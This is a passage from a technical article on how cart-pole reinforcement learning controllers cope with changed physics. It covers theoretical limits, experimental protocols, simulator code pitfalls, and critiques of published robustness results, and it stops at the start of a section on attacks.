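To stop a fall, the controller has to respond to the full current tilt, which has grown by a factor of e^(*λd*) since its latest reading, the same factor as in the table above. It therefore has to scale up its response by that factor, and because it can't distinguish a real fall from noise that looks like one, it scales up the noise too. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle describe as typical in the literature, a one-millimetre error at the worst frequency would move the tip of the default pole by at least 3.3 millimetres, and the tip of a pole half as long by at least 5.4.

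Without delay, the limit is 1 for every length, so short sticks are no worse than long ones by this measure. Leong and Doyle admit that it sounds odd for short sticks to be harder to balance with a delay, since tall objects usually seem less stable, and suggest checking it at home with an extendable pointer. Weight matters much less than length. By their calculation, a 20-kilogram gym bar is hardly more difficult to balance than a light stick of the same length, though it tires the arm.

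A more sophisticated controller can't avoid the limit by filtering. Leong and Doyle also show that a weighted average of the logarithm of the amplification, taken over all frequencies, is at least *λd*. If the controller suppresses noise at some frequencies, it has to amplify it more at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. They use this effect to explain why a stick that is hard to balance tends to sway more widely.

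These are mathematical results about a linear model with no limit on the push. Leong and Doyle checked them only informally, but cite laboratory studies of stick balancing that agree with the results. The recoverable region is instead calculated for a limited push with perfect, immediate readings. A variant can therefore pass both tests and still be too hard to balance.

### What the controller can see

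The height of the watched point matters even more than the length of the stick. For a uniform stick, the dividing line is two-thirds of the way up. If the controller sees only the position of a point below that line, the cart can move one way while the pole leans the other, so that the watched point stays still as the tilt grows. This hidden motion has a growth rate of its own, *q*, which falls towards *λ* as the point moves down the stick. The closer the two rates are, the harder it is to detect a fall. Leong and Doyle show that the limit on noise rises to

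```
worst-case amplification ≥ e^(λ d) × (q + λ) / (q − λ)
```

For Gym's one-metre pole with no delay, this gives at least 3.1 for a controller that measures the pole's midpoint and about 57 for one that measures only the cart. In CartPole-v1, the problem arises only if an experimenter withholds some of the four readings.

Balancing from the cart's position alone is possible in theory. But according to *Balancing a Stick with Eyes Shut* (2023), any controller that does this in an ordinary single feedback loop must itself be unstable, meaning that its internal signals don't settle down when it is disconnected from the cart. The paper avoids this by adding a second stable component in parallel, and demonstrates the method on numerical examples.

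In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether limits of this kind also affect controllers that learn from data. They simulated a one-metre pole in front of a camera and made its top invisible, so the controller had to rely on the highest visible point. The controller received either that point's exact position, an estimate from depth images, or a noisier estimate from colour images. A reinforcement learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic chose each push based on the last 200 estimates. An episode lasted at most 500 steps and ended early if the pole leaned more than 15 degrees or the cart moved more than 0.6 metres from the centre.

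The table gives the learned policies' average return over 100 episodes and, in brackets, the share of episodes that lasted all 500 steps. The second column is calculated from the paper's formula, which places the pole's mass at its tip and has no delay term.

| Visible height | Least worst-case amplification | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 500 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 420 (58%) |
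| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 500 (100%) | 500 (99%) | 252 (1%) |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 500 (100%) | 471 (69%) | 125 (0%) |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 89 (0%) | 93 (0%) | 81 (0%) |

Between 1.0 and 0.8 metres, the results follow the theory well. Hiding the top of the pole does no visible harm when the readings are exact, a little harm when they are slightly noisy, and a great deal of harm when they are noisier. The estimates from colour images were off by only about 0.25 per cent of the position's range, so small errors caused the harm.

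The limit on noise amplification can't explain the failure in the last row, because exact readings contain no noise to amplify. Xu and colleagues also built controllers by a classical method, *H*<sub>∞</sub> design, which fits a linear model to recorded data and then looks for a controller with low worst-case amplification. When they fitted the model to recordings of the full state, the resulting controllers could balance the pole at a visible height of 0.7 metres from starting tilts of more than 6 degrees, even when given only colour images. Episodes started within 2.9 degrees of vertical, so a policy that could balance the pole very probably existed and the learning algorithm failed to find it. Xu and colleagues suggest that in the harder settings only a nearly optimal policy earns a useful reward, which would leave the algorithm little to learn from.

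The classical controllers did worse than the learned ones in most of the other comparisons, when they had to rely on models fitted to the visible point alone. At a visible height of 0.8 metres with exact readings, they lasted the full 500 steps in 26 per cent of episodes, while the learned policies did so in all of them. They tended either to balance the pole perfectly or to drop it almost at once, depending on whether it started inside their region of attraction. A variant may therefore be possible to balance even if a classical controller fails on it.

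Some of the same researchers later studied linear controllers designed to withstand a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*). Such a controller performs somewhat worse than an ordinary one when the worst-case disturbances are absent. The researchers proved that this loss stays small if a push can easily move the system in every direction of its state, and derived a similar result for how well the sensors reveal the state. In their simulations, a system that was both hard to move and hard to observe lost more performance to robustness than either weakness alone would suggest.

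## How is a parameter-variation experiment set up, and what can go wrong?

Researchers use the word "robustness" for two different things. In a zero-shot test, they train a policy on the nominal values, then change the physics and see whether the same policy still balances the pole. In a retraining test, they change the physics first and see whether a learning algorithm with unchanged settings can still learn to balance the pole from scratch. An algorithm can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, its policies might drop a longer pole immediately, even though the algorithm easily learns to balance that pole when trained on it.

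### A retraining test

Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) ran a retraining test on CartPole-v1 in *Reliable Policy Iteration*. Their algorithm, RPI, builds on policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between estimating how good each action is under the current policy and switching to the actions with the best estimates. When a neural network makes the estimates, its errors can make the policy worse. RPI penalizes estimates that are too high, which is meant to keep them at or below the true return.

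One experiment halved and doubled gravity, cart mass and pole mass one at a time, which gave six variants. Every algorithm was trained on each variant with ten seeds, using settings tuned on the unmodified task. RPI scored higher than DQN and Double DQN, two standard methods that also pick actions by estimated value, and about the same as PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. All four were fairly stable across the variants.

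However, the six variants are mild. The four mass changes alter the growth rate by only about 3 per cent, according to the formulas in the previous section. The narrowest recoverable region, under doubled gravity, still extends to 27 degrees. Eshwar and colleagues did not vary the pole's length.

DQN also scored lower than RPI and PPO on the default physics, so its lower scores under changed physics are not evidence that the changes hurt it. With 64 units in each network layer, DQN averaged 61 and Double DQN 68 on the default physics, while RPI and PPO both averaged 99. A fairer measure of robustness would be each algorithm's drop from its own score on the default physics.

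These scores are discounted returns with *γ* at 0.99, so the maximum is 99.34 instead of 500. Discounting compresses the top of the scale, so a policy that drops the pole after 200 steps scores 86.6, and one that lasts 300 steps scores 95.1, which looks nearly perfect on a graph.

### Choosing the variants

An experimenter first chooses which values to vary. CARL, a free library, lets users change the physical values of well-known environments (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, *CARL*, 2021). Its term for one set of values is a *context*. All the contexts of a task share the same observations and actions, but they may differ in the rules of motion, the reward or the starting states. To add a pole of twice the length, a user copies the default context, doubles `pole_length` and gives CARL both contexts (AutoML, *The CARL Environment*).

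The table compares the limits in AutoML's *CARL Classic Control Environments* with the ranges in two other tools, Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole* and GalilAI's *Classic-control envs from Gymnasium with physics and visual factor variations*. The user picks the values within CARL's limits.

| Value | CARL | Facebook | GalilAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (m/s²) | 0.1 or more | 4.8 to 14.8 | 4.9 to 14.7 |
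| Cart mass (kg) | 0.1 to 10 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Pole mass (kg) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Half-length (m) | 0.05 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Push (N) | 1 to 100 | −10 to 10 | 5 to 15 |

In half of all draws from Facebook's range for the push, the value is negative, so the action for "right" pushes the cart left. A policy can handle this only if it can determine which way its actions push the cart. Facebook's simulator gives the policy the drawn values along with each observation.

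Varying one value at a time shows which change caused a failure and needs few variants. Five settings for each of six values take 25 variants if the default is one of the five, whereas every combination would take 15,625. But this method can miss the effects of combined changes. The default task is still possible with either a 10-kilogram cart or a 1-newton push, but with both, recovery is impossible from about four in five starting positions. A compromise is to test a few hundred random combinations.

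Most experiments keep the parameter values fixed during an episode. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) treats this as typical but allows for slow drift, such as growing friction in a worn robot joint. A sudden change mid-episode is a different test, because the controller must handle it at whatever tilt and speed the pole has at that moment.

The experimenter must also decide whether to show the policy the changed values. According to AutoML's *CARL*, a post by the library's developers, CARL can append these values to the observation or hide them. If the pole's length varies and the policy can't see it, the four usual readings no longer determine what happens next. An ordinary network that sees only the current readings can't work out the length, but a policy with memory could infer it from how the pole responded to the last few pushes.

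Giving the network the physical parameters as inputs helps only if they varied during training. A network that always received 0.5 as the pole's half-length could not learn what other values mean, so a new value may change its actions unpredictably.

If a policy is trained on half-lengths from 0.25 to 0.75 metres, a test at 0.6 metres measures interpolation and a test at 1.0 metre measures extrapolation. For a policy trained only on the nominal values, every variant requires extrapolation. CARL also suggests an intermediate case, in which pole length and cart mass are varied separately in training and together in testing. Distance from the training range is a poor guide to difficulty. Going from 0.25 metres down to 0.125 raises the growth rate by 41 per cent, while going from 0.75 up to 1.0 lowers it by 13 per cent.

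### Average, worst case or threshold

The scoring rule can determine which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy A scores 500 on nine variants and 10 on a tenth, while policy B scores 451 on all ten. Both average 451, but A's worst score is 10 and B's is 451. If passing a variant requires 475 points, A passes nine and B passes none.

An average score depends on how many easy variants the experimenter included. A worst-case score depends only on the harshest variant, so every policy scores poorly if no controller could balance it. Benjamins and colleagues describe both the mean over a set of test variants and the score on one very hard variant as reasonable goals for different purposes. Publishing the score for each variant is safest, because readers can then combine the scores by their own rule.

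### A protocol

The following procedure is for a zero-shot test:

```
choose the values to vary and their ranges
mark the variants that no controller could balance
split the rest into tuning variants and test variants
choose the algorithm's settings without using the test variants
draw one list of 100 starting states

for each of 10 seeds:
    train a policy on the nominal values
    for each test variant:
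        build a new simulator and check its physics
        run one episode from each starting state
        record the steps survived and the cause of any failure

run a classical controller on the same variants and starting states
report the mean, the spread between seeds and the worst seed per variant
```

For a retraining test, the training step moves inside the inner loop, so each seed produces a separate policy for every variant. Using the same starting states throughout removes one source of random variation from the comparison.

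Comparing algorithms can require more than ten seeds. In Eshwar and colleagues' ten-seed results on the default task with only eight units per layer, DQN averaged 42 with a standard deviation of 27, and Double DQN averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 18. The 20-point gap is only about twice its standard error, which leaves some doubt about which algorithm is better. With two or three seeds, Double DQN could easily have scored higher.

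Tuning on separate variants keeps the test scores from being biased. An experimenter who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that scores best on the test variants has partly selected for luck on those variants. Benjamins and colleagues trace this concern to a 2011 proposal by Whiteson and others to evaluate algorithms on a whole set of environments, which would prevent overfitting to one. Eshwar and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning only on the default task, but they gave Double DQN the settings tuned for DQN, which may have put Double DQN at a disadvantage.

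Ideally, the experiment includes two versions of the classical controller. One keeps the weights designed for the nominal values, so it has the same handicap as the trained policy. The other has new weights for each variant and shows roughly what is achievable for that variant.

The baseline controller has to work on the default task before any parameters are varied. Scientific Python's *Practical Work*, a teaching notebook, tests several controllers on the 200-step version of the task. A rule that uses only the pole's angle lasts about 42 steps, and one that adds the angular velocity lasts the full 200. A PID controller, a standard industrial type that responds to an error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, lasts 9 steps with the notebook's placeholder settings, no better than always pushing left. Using that controller as the classical baseline would make the default task look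 impossible.

### Errors in the code

Gymnasium's `make` function, which creates the environment, has no argument for changing the physics. To make the cart heavier, an experimenter has to overwrite a variable inside the simulator, and the change can fail without an error message.

One such failure comes from wrappers, layers of code around the simulator that add features such as the time limit. The notebook suggests changing the push through `env.env.force_mag`, which reaches one layer down. That worked in older versions of Gym, but `make` now returns a simulator inside three wrappers. Setting `env.env.force_mag` therefore creates an unused variable on the second wrapper, and the cart keeps its 10-newton push. Setting `env.unwrapped.force_mag` changes the push in the simulator itself. Building the simulator directly from its class avoids the wrappers but also loses the time limit, as noted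 in a comment in a copy of the code from Google (2020).

An experiment can also go wrong when the code stores values calculated from the original parameters. A March 2023 copy of Gymnasium's source file, adapted by a GitHub user, computes the total mass and the product of pole mass and half-length once, when it builds the environment, and uses the stored results in the equations of motion. If the experimenter later changes a mass or the length, the stored values don't update. The table shows the consequences.

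| Variable changed alone | Correct growth rate (1/s) and edge of region (rad) | What the code simulates |
|---|---|---|
| `masscart` from 1 to 5 | 3.86 and 0.20 | 3.97 and 0.93, the default physics |
| `masspole` from 0.1 to 1 | 4.85 and 0.51 | 6.80 and 0.93 |
| `length` from 0.5 to 1 | 2.81 and 0.93 | 2.81 and 0.93, with the cart's acceleration about 3 per cent off |

The first row is the most misleading. The equations never use `masscart` directly, so changing it alone has no effect, and every policy looks perfectly robust to a heavier cart. Increasing `masspole` alone makes the pole fall too fast, while the push still acts as if the total mass had not changed. If `masspole` exceeds about 1.47 kilograms, the denominator in the formula for the pole's acceleration becomes negative when the pole is near vertical, and gravity pulls the pole upright. Gravity, push force and time step are safe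 to change alone because the code reads them at every step.

Facebook's simulator avoids the error by recomputing both stored values at every step. In any simulator, a single push is enough to check for the error. With a 5-kilogram cart and a motionless pole leaning 0.05 radians to the right, one push to the right should give the pole an angular velocity of −0.045 radians per second. A result of −0.276 means the simulator is still using a cart mass of one kilogram.

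The meaning of "length" also varies between libraries. In Myriad, a simulation library, `pole_length` defaults to 0.5 and, according to a comment, holds half the pole's length. In appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, `length` defaults to 1.0 and holds the full length. Setting the variable to 0.7 therefore gives a 1.4-metre pole in Myriad and a 0.7-metre pole in appliedAI's version. Doubling the default gives a two-metre pole in both, so stating changes as multiples is safer.

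Changing the time step affects the score itself. CARL allows steps from 0.002 to 0.2 seconds, so 500 steps can last anywhere from 1 to 100 seconds. Seconds survived are therefore a better score than steps when the time step varies.

### Different tasks under the same name

Even correctly coded experiments may not be comparable. Benjamins and colleagues developed CARL partly because papers on generalization tested different pole lengths or drew them from different distributions. The default task also differs between versions. The last column of the table uses the full equations to compare how much control the push gives in three versions. The third version is from MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.cart_pole*.

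| Version | Cart and pole (kg) | Largest push (N) | Steepest lean at which a full push holds the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | 1 and 0.1 | 10 | 43° |
| appliedAI Institute | 1 and 0.1 | 30 | 70° |
| MushroomRL | 8 and 2 | 50 | 27° |

The rules differ as well. appliedAI's version lets the pole lean 24 degrees before the episode ends. MushroomRL adds random noise of up to 10 newtons to the push, and its default time limit is 200 steps in one version of the code and 3,000 in another. ExcitingSystems' *Source code for exciting_environments.cart_pole.cart_pole_env* uses the name "CartPole-v0", the same as Gym's older version, for a task in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller can vary how hard it pushes.

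Small edits can change a task even when its description stays the same. The GitHub user who adapted Gymnasium's file in 2023 described the result as exactly the same except that the push was continuous. But in the single-environment version, an episode ends only when the pole turns 720 degrees or the cart leaves the track. The version that runs several environments at once keeps the 12-degree limit but uses time steps of 0.002 seconds, so a full score of 500 means one second of balance.

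Official versions of a task change too. Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, which documents a related task that Eshwar and colleagues also used, reports that version 5 corrected the reward. Earlier versions gave a reward even for the step on which the pole fell, so the same failed episode scores slightly less in version 5.

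## How well do trained controllers cope when the physics changes?

On cart-pole, an ordinary policy that has fully learned the default task usually copes with moderate changes to the pole and the push. Training it on varied physics makes it almost perfect within the range it was trained on. There is weaker evidence that robust training does even better, partly because some of the policies it was compared with had apparently not mastered the original task.

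### Training on one set of values or on many

The broadest comparison, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), varied the push, the pole's half-length and the pole's mass in Gym's cart-pole. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps and counted as a success if the pole stayed up for at least 195.

The task has three versions. The Deterministic version keeps the default values. At every reset, the Random version draws a new push force of 5 to 15 newtons, pole half-length of 0.25 to 0.75 metres and pole mass of 0.05 to 0.5 kilograms. The Extreme version draws all three values from just outside their Random ranges. Training on the Random version is a form of domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical values during training to expose the policy to many variants.

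Packer and colleagues trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000, with five runs of every algorithm. They chose each algorithm's settings on the version it was trained on, so the variants did not influence the settings for policies trained on the default values. The default score is the success rate of policies trained and tested on the Deterministic version, and the interpolation score is the same measure for the Random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three success rates: those of policies trained on Deterministic and tested on Random, trained on Deterministic and tested on Extreme, and trained on Random and tested on Extreme.

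The table gives the cart-pole results in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs where it exceeds 1. A2C is an actor–critic method. EPOpt and RL² are add-ons meant to help an ordinary algorithm generalize.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 100 | 100 | 94 ± 9 |
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 86 ± 13 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 15 ± 17 | 43 ± 3 | 10 ± 9 |
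| EPOpt with PPO | 100 | 99 | 74 ± 12 |
| RL² with A2C | 21 ± 40 | 0 | 0 |
| RL² with PPO | 87 ± 13 | 54 ± 35 | 51 ± 15 |

The last column does not list the zero-shot results separately, but a lower bound for them can be calculated from it. None of the three success rates can exceed 100 per cent, so A2C's extrapolation score of 93.6 implies that each of them averaged at least 82 per cent. A2C policies trained only on the default physics therefore balanced the pole in at least 82 per cent of the Extreme episodes, although Packer and colleagues had picked the ranges by hand so that such policies would struggle on the Random version and fail on the Extreme one. For PPO the same calculation gives at least 64 per cent.

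Domain randomization did even better within its own range, where both ordinary algorithms succeeded in every episode. This is another ceiling effect, so the interpolation score can't rank A2C against PPO. The Random version is also fairly easy. By the formulas for growth rate and recoverable region, its fastest-falling pole has a growth rate of 6.3 per second, compared with 4.0 by default. Even with the weakest push and the heaviest pole, the recoverable region extends to 19 degrees, well past the 12 degrees at which an episode ends.

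The gap between A2C's and PPO's extrapolation scores is about as large as its standard error, so five runs are too few to say which is more robust.

Training on varied physics did not visibly hurt performance on the default task. Packer and colleagues found that policies trained on the Random version sometimes did better on the default values than policies trained on those values alone, and that cart-pole training was usually steadier when the physics varied. One possible reason is that varied training penalizes habits such as wide swings, which earn a full score on the default pole but end in a fall on some of the faster ones.

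### Why one policy can balance many poles

These success rates are less remarkable because a fixed linear rule can handle a wide range of poles. A linear policy that weights only the angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*, in the ratio *k* to 1, keeps the pole near the line *ω* = −*kθ*, where the tilt shrinks at the rate *k* whatever the pole's length.

Length matters only for whether the push is strong enough to hold the pole on the line. Staying there requires an angular acceleration of *k*²*θ*. Comparing this with what the push can produce in the linear formula gives the condition

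```
| θ | < b / | k²/λ² − 1 |        with b = F/(M g)
```

where *λ* is the growth rate. Take *k* = 4 per second, which suits the default pole. With the default push, the limit is about 1.2 radians for a pole a quarter of the default length and 0.9 radians for one of twice the length. With the weakest push in the Random version and its shortest, heaviest pole, it is 0.57 radians. The episode ends at 0.21 radians, so the condition never fails in time to matter.

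The calculation leaves out the cart's position and the 0.02-second time step, which both cause some trouble in practice. A single push turns the quarter-length pole four times as fast as the default one, so the short pole rocks more widely around the line. But the result still means that a controller can be robust to these changes without any special training and without performing any worse on the default pole.

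When a trained network fails to balance a longer pole, the cause is more likely to be the network than the pole. Training on one set of physical values does little to correct the network's pushes at tilts and speeds it rarely meets. A changed pole can bring it into those states, where its choice of push depends partly on its random starting weights.

### Training on the hardest episodes

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over the variants, so a policy can have a high average while failing on a few of them. EPOpt is designed to prevent this. It runs a batch of episodes, each with newly drawn physics, and updates the policy using only the fraction *ε* with the lowest returns.

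Packer and colleagues trained EPOpt in batches of 100 episodes. It learned from every episode in the first 100 batches, and after that from only the worst tenth of each batch. Training ran for 15,000 episodes, so it used only 500 of the last 5,000. On cart-pole, EPOpt with PPO scored 74 per cent on extrapolation and plain PPO scored 86, but the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn the task.

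Some of that failure is unrelated to changed physics. In the Deterministic version every episode has the same pole, so the worst tenth of episodes are those with awkward starts or unlucky pushes, which the policies in this study chose partly at random. Training on only those episodes discards the rest of the data and teaches the policy nothing about robustness. EPOpt with PPO did improve results on tasks where the controller can vary the size of its action, so the cart-pole scores don't show that the method fails in general.

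Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments may generalize better than specialized ones. Their cart-pole results support a slightly weaker claim. Ordinary training left almost no room for improvement, and the specialized methods introduced training problems.

### The worst-case objective

EPOpt is a softened version of an older idea from control theory and operations research. A robust objective asks for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable model in some set:

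```
choose π to maximize    min   J(π, p)
                      p in P
```

Here *π* is the policy, *P* is the set of models (often called the uncertainty set), and *J*(*π*, *p*) is the policy's expected return if the world behaves like model *p*. The objective applies the worst-case scoring rule to training instead of testing.

On cart-pole, a controller can meet this objective without giving up performance in ordinary conditions to protect against unlikely ones. Such excess caution is the usual worry about the objective. If some policy lasts 500 steps with every pole in the set, it has the highest average as well as the best worst case. The linear rule and the perfect interpolation scores suggest that such a policy exists for fairly wide ranges of poles.

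Learning such a policy is harder than stating the goal. Most methods work one step at a time, with a modified version of the critic's error from 1983. After each push, instead of using the value *V* of the next state, they use the lowest value among the next states that the models in the set predict:

```
target = r + γ   min   V(next state under p)
               p in P
```

This shortcut gives the imagined opponent extra power because it takes the minimum afresh at every step, which lets the model change from one step to the next. If the set contains fifteen pole lengths, the policy trains against a pole that may be short at one step and long 0.02 seconds later. No real pole behaves like this, and a policy trained this way may be more cautious than any fixed length requires. The assumption that permits these changes is called rectangularity. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian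 Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position separately, even when no single opponent would play all of those replies.

### An early test with pole length

Derman and colleagues tested four versions of DQN on cart-pole in 2019. They trained each at a nominal pole length of 0.75, then ran it at various other lengths for 200 episodes of up to 200 steps. Plain DQN did not account for possible changes. Robust DQN used the worst-case target over fifteen lengths drawn from a normal distribution around 0.75. DQN-UBE instead added a bonus for trying actions whose value was uncertain. DQN-URBE, their own method, combined the worst-case target with such a bonus.

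Robust DQN was stable across pole lengths but scored poorly at the nominal length. DQN-UBE was the most sensitive to changes in length. DQN-URBE, which combines the two approaches, scored best at the nominal length and at greater lengths.

Robust DQN is the clearest case in these studies of a controller that gained robustness but scored lower under the original physics. Derman and colleagues attribute the lower score to excessive caution, and point out that the policy visited only a narrow range of cart positions and pole angles. That explanation better fits another of their experiments, where a simulated rover on a grid learned to avoid failure by never heading for its goal. A cart-pole controller can't avoid failure by refusing the task. Good balancing normally keeps the cart and pole within a narrow range, and since the score counts only steps survived, a low score means that the pole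 fell or the cart ran off the track. It seems more likely that robust DQN had not finished learning, and that the bonus helped because it made the algorithm try more pushes.

The policies that lost points with longer poles did so even though a longer pole falls more slowly and is, in that respect, easier to balance.

### When the set of models leaves out the changed pole

The relevance of a robust objective depends on how closely its uncertainty set matches the changes the controller will face. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) propose an algorithm that learns a robust policy by interacting only with the nominal environment. They prove bounds on how much worst-case return it loses while learning, and test a version called RFL-TV on CartPole-v1.

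Their set contains every model whose predictions lie within a distance *σ* of the nominal model's for each state and action. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. It suits systems with a lot of randomness, but cart-pole has none after the start, so each model predicts a single next state with certainty. If a longer pole changes the next state even slightly, the two predictions have no outcome in common and their distance is 1, the maximum. With *σ* at 0.5, the value Ghosh and colleagues used for changes in force and length, the set therefore excludes every model with a longer pole or a weaker push, however small the change.

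It does contain a model in which the pole suddenly fails with probability *σ* at every step, whatever the controller does. Ghosh and colleagues assume that failure is permanent and earns nothing, as it does in cart-pole. Under that assumption, the sudden failure is the worst model in the set, and the robust target reduces to

```
target = r + γ (1 − σ) V(next state)
```

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With *γ* at 0.99 and *σ* at 0.5, the discount factor becomes 0.495, and a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. A controller that optimized this objective exactly would be extremely short-sighted, and it is hard to see how that would help it balance a longer pole.

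The neural version of RFL-TV used in the tests doesn't optimize the objective exactly. It adds a correction, computed by a separate network, to the ordinary target. In the published pseudocode, that network learns to bring the correction within a set distance of zero, 0.5 in the force and length tests. If this training succeeds, RFL-TV's target stays close to the ordinary one. Its gains could then come partly from other features, such as learning two value networks and using the lower estimate, a common remedy for plain DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

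### Large gains over weak baselines

RFL-TV scored well. Ghosh and colleagues trained it for 500 episodes under the nominal physics and changed the physics only at test time, with three seeds and 20 test episodes for each setting. They compared it with DQN and two versions of GOLF, another method that learns values.

RFL-TV scored near the maximum of 500 at every pole length tested, from 25 to 200 per cent of nominal. The best of the other methods scored between about 330 and 480. The tested lengths include the nominal one, so the other methods apparently fell short of a full score even with the physics unchanged. Much of RFL-TV's advantage may be that it had learned the original task better. Packer and colleagues' ordinary policies, which trained for thirty times as many episodes, would have been a stronger comparison, although their test lasted only 200 steps.

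The results for a weaker push leave more room for improvement. With the push cut by 40 to 80 per cent, to between 6 and 2 newtons, RFL-TV averaged about 150 to 400 steps, DQN stayed below about 260, and the GOLF versions mostly scored between 60 and 380. At cuts of around 40 to 50 per cent, RFL-TV led GOLF by only 5 to 15 per cent. Every permitted start is still recoverable with pushes of 2 to 6 newtons, so none of the methods came close to what the physics allows. The test also included a push of zero, where all policies perform equally because the controller's actions have no effect.

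Ghosh and colleagues also report that RFL-TV earned much higher returns than OPROVI-TV, a tabular method they describe as an exact solver of the robust problem. When the length changed, RFL-TV with *σ* at 0.6 typically scored 150 to 300 per cent higher. RFL-TV is an approximation, so such a large advantage suggests that the two methods were not solving the same problem. A tabular method has to divide the state into boxes, as BOXES did, and a coarse division may well have lowered returns by more than the robust objective raised them.

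The choice of settings adds some further doubt. Ghosh and colleagues tried three tolerances for the correction and reported the best one for each type of change (0 for random pushes, 0.5 for force and length). A user who doesn't know which change to expect couldn't choose the tolerance this way. Enlarging the correction network from 64 to 256 units per layer also raised returns under changed pole lengths by roughly 100 to 250 per cent, more than the reported advantage over the best competing method.

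### An opponent that chooses the pole

A more natural uncertainty set for cart-pole consists of physical values. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, let an imagined opponent choose the pole's mass and length. During training they draw sample poles uniformly, with a mass between 0.05 and 0.2 kilograms and a length between 0.25 and 0.75. For each sample *z*₀, the opponent looks for a pole *z* on which the policy does badly, and pays a price for moving away from the sample:

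```
loss = average over samples z₀ of   max  [ −J(π, z) − c |z − z₀|² ]
                                     z
```

The constant *c* sets the penalty for moving away from the sampled poles. A very high penalty keeps the opponent at those poles, which turns the method back into domain randomization, while a low one lets it choose the worst pole it can find. The main cart-pole experiment uses *c* = 1. If the return counts steps, and mass and length are in kilograms and metres, the penalty for moving from the shortest pole to the longest is only 0.25, equal to a quarter of one step of balancing, so the opponent is close to a pure worst-case search.

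Searching for the worst poles is difficult. The usual method starts at each sampled pole and changes it in small steps that make the policy do worse. It can stop at a pole that is worse only than those close to it, and miss a much worse one elsewhere. Two samples can also end up at a pair of bad poles that they could have reached with less total movement by swapping destinations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the best opponent never wastes movement in this way, and that any waste gives a lower limit on how far an opponent is from the best one.

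They offer two remedies. Multi-start particle ascent pools the bad poles found for all samples in a batch and moves each sample to the one that suits it best. ICNN-DRO trains a neural network to map each sampled pole to a bad one, and the network's structure rules out wasteful swaps. The problem arises only when at least two values vary together. If the opponent could change only the length, ordinary uphill steps, if small enough, would never cross over, though they could still stop at a local peak.

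Each policy ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps on the original physics, on three easier variants (a light pole, a long pole and soft gravity) and on three harder ones (a heavy pole, a short pole and strong gravity). The harder variants lay outside the training range. ICNN-DRO lasted longest in all seven settings, and its lead was especially large on the harder variants. Multi-start particle ascent came second. In this experiment, worst-case training outperformed plain domain randomization over the same range of poles, on the original physics as well as the variants.

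This is better evidence for robust training than the earlier studies provide, because the opponent and the test change the same kind of thing. The gravity variants are a partial exception, because gravity never varied in training. Short poles may have partly prepared the policies for strong gravity, since both raise the growth rate.

Two comparisons would make the result more convincing. One is with EPOpt, a much simpler method with nearly the same goal, which was not among the six baselines. The other is to run a policy on a grid of masses and lengths and check whether the opponent finds the worst pole, which would be easy with only two physical values to vary. The 1,000 test episodes make each policy's score precise, but they don't show how much policies vary between training runs.

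Packer and colleagues remark that a very light and long pole would be harder to balance, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues list light poles and long poles among the easier variants. The growth rate of the pole's tilt supports the later view, since making a pole lighter or longer slows its fall. A policy can still do worse on a long pole if it learned its timing on a short one.

### Policies that adapt

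All of these methods look for one policy that works on every pole. RL² instead uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so that the policy can infer which pole it is balancing. Besides the four readings, the network receives its previous push, the previous reward and a signal showing whether the last episode ended. Packer and colleagues kept the physics fixed for two episodes at a time, so the network could use what it learned about the pole in the first episode during the second.

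RL² mostly failed with A2C. Its average success rate on the default task was 21 per cent with a standard deviation of 40, which is consistent with one run that learned the task and four that learned almost nothing. Packer and colleagues then varied the number of consecutive episodes with the same physics. With one episode, RL² with A2C scored 100 per cent on interpolation and 88 per cent on extrapolation. With five, it scored zero on both. More time with the same pole should have helped the network to identify it, so the drop was probably due to the difficulty of training a network on longer sequences.

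Even the successful version did no better than plain A2C without memory, which scored 100 and 94. Memory could add little on these variants because a policy without information about the pole's properties can balance nearly all of them. A fair test of adaptation would need variants that require conflicting responses, such as a simulator that sometimes reverses the push.

Derman and colleagues tested a slower form of adaptation, in which the algorithm keeps learning after the change. They trained robust DQN and DQN-URBE with a pole length of 0.75 until performance settled, then changed the length to 1.25 and continued training. DQN-URBE had learned more slowly before the change, but it recovered quickly and reached the maximum score. Robust DQN never returned to its earlier level. Recovering this way takes many episodes, and the pole falls in many of them, which is harmless in a simulator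 but could be expensive on a real cart.

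## What do attacks on a cart-pole controller measure?

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a controller fail, so its result depends on the attacker as well as the controller. An attacker who can override every push will drop the pole in eight or nine steps whatever the policy, because the physics sets that time. Attacks reveal differences between policies only when the attacker's power is limited.

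### What defines an attack

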